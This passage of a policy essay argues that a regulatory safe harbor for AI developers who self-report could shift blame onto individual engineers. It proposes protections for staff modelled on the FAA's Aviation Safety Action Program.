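A safe harbor for the company could make things worse for its staff. If leniency depends on the violation being inadvertent, the company has a reason to describe it as one engineer's slip and say little about the managers who removed the safeguards. The engineer would then take the blame in the way Elish described, while the company was credited for reporting candidly.

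The FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program can protect airline employees who report their own errors. The airline and the agency, usually with the employees' union, agree in advance on how to treat these employees. A committee with a member from each decides whether to accept a report. If it does, the airline may not use the report to discipline the employee, and the FAA may not use it as evidence in an enforcement case. Crimes and deliberate falsification are excluded. Most engineers at AI developers have no union to negotiate such terms, so a regulator could make equivalent protection for staff a condition of any leniency toward the company.
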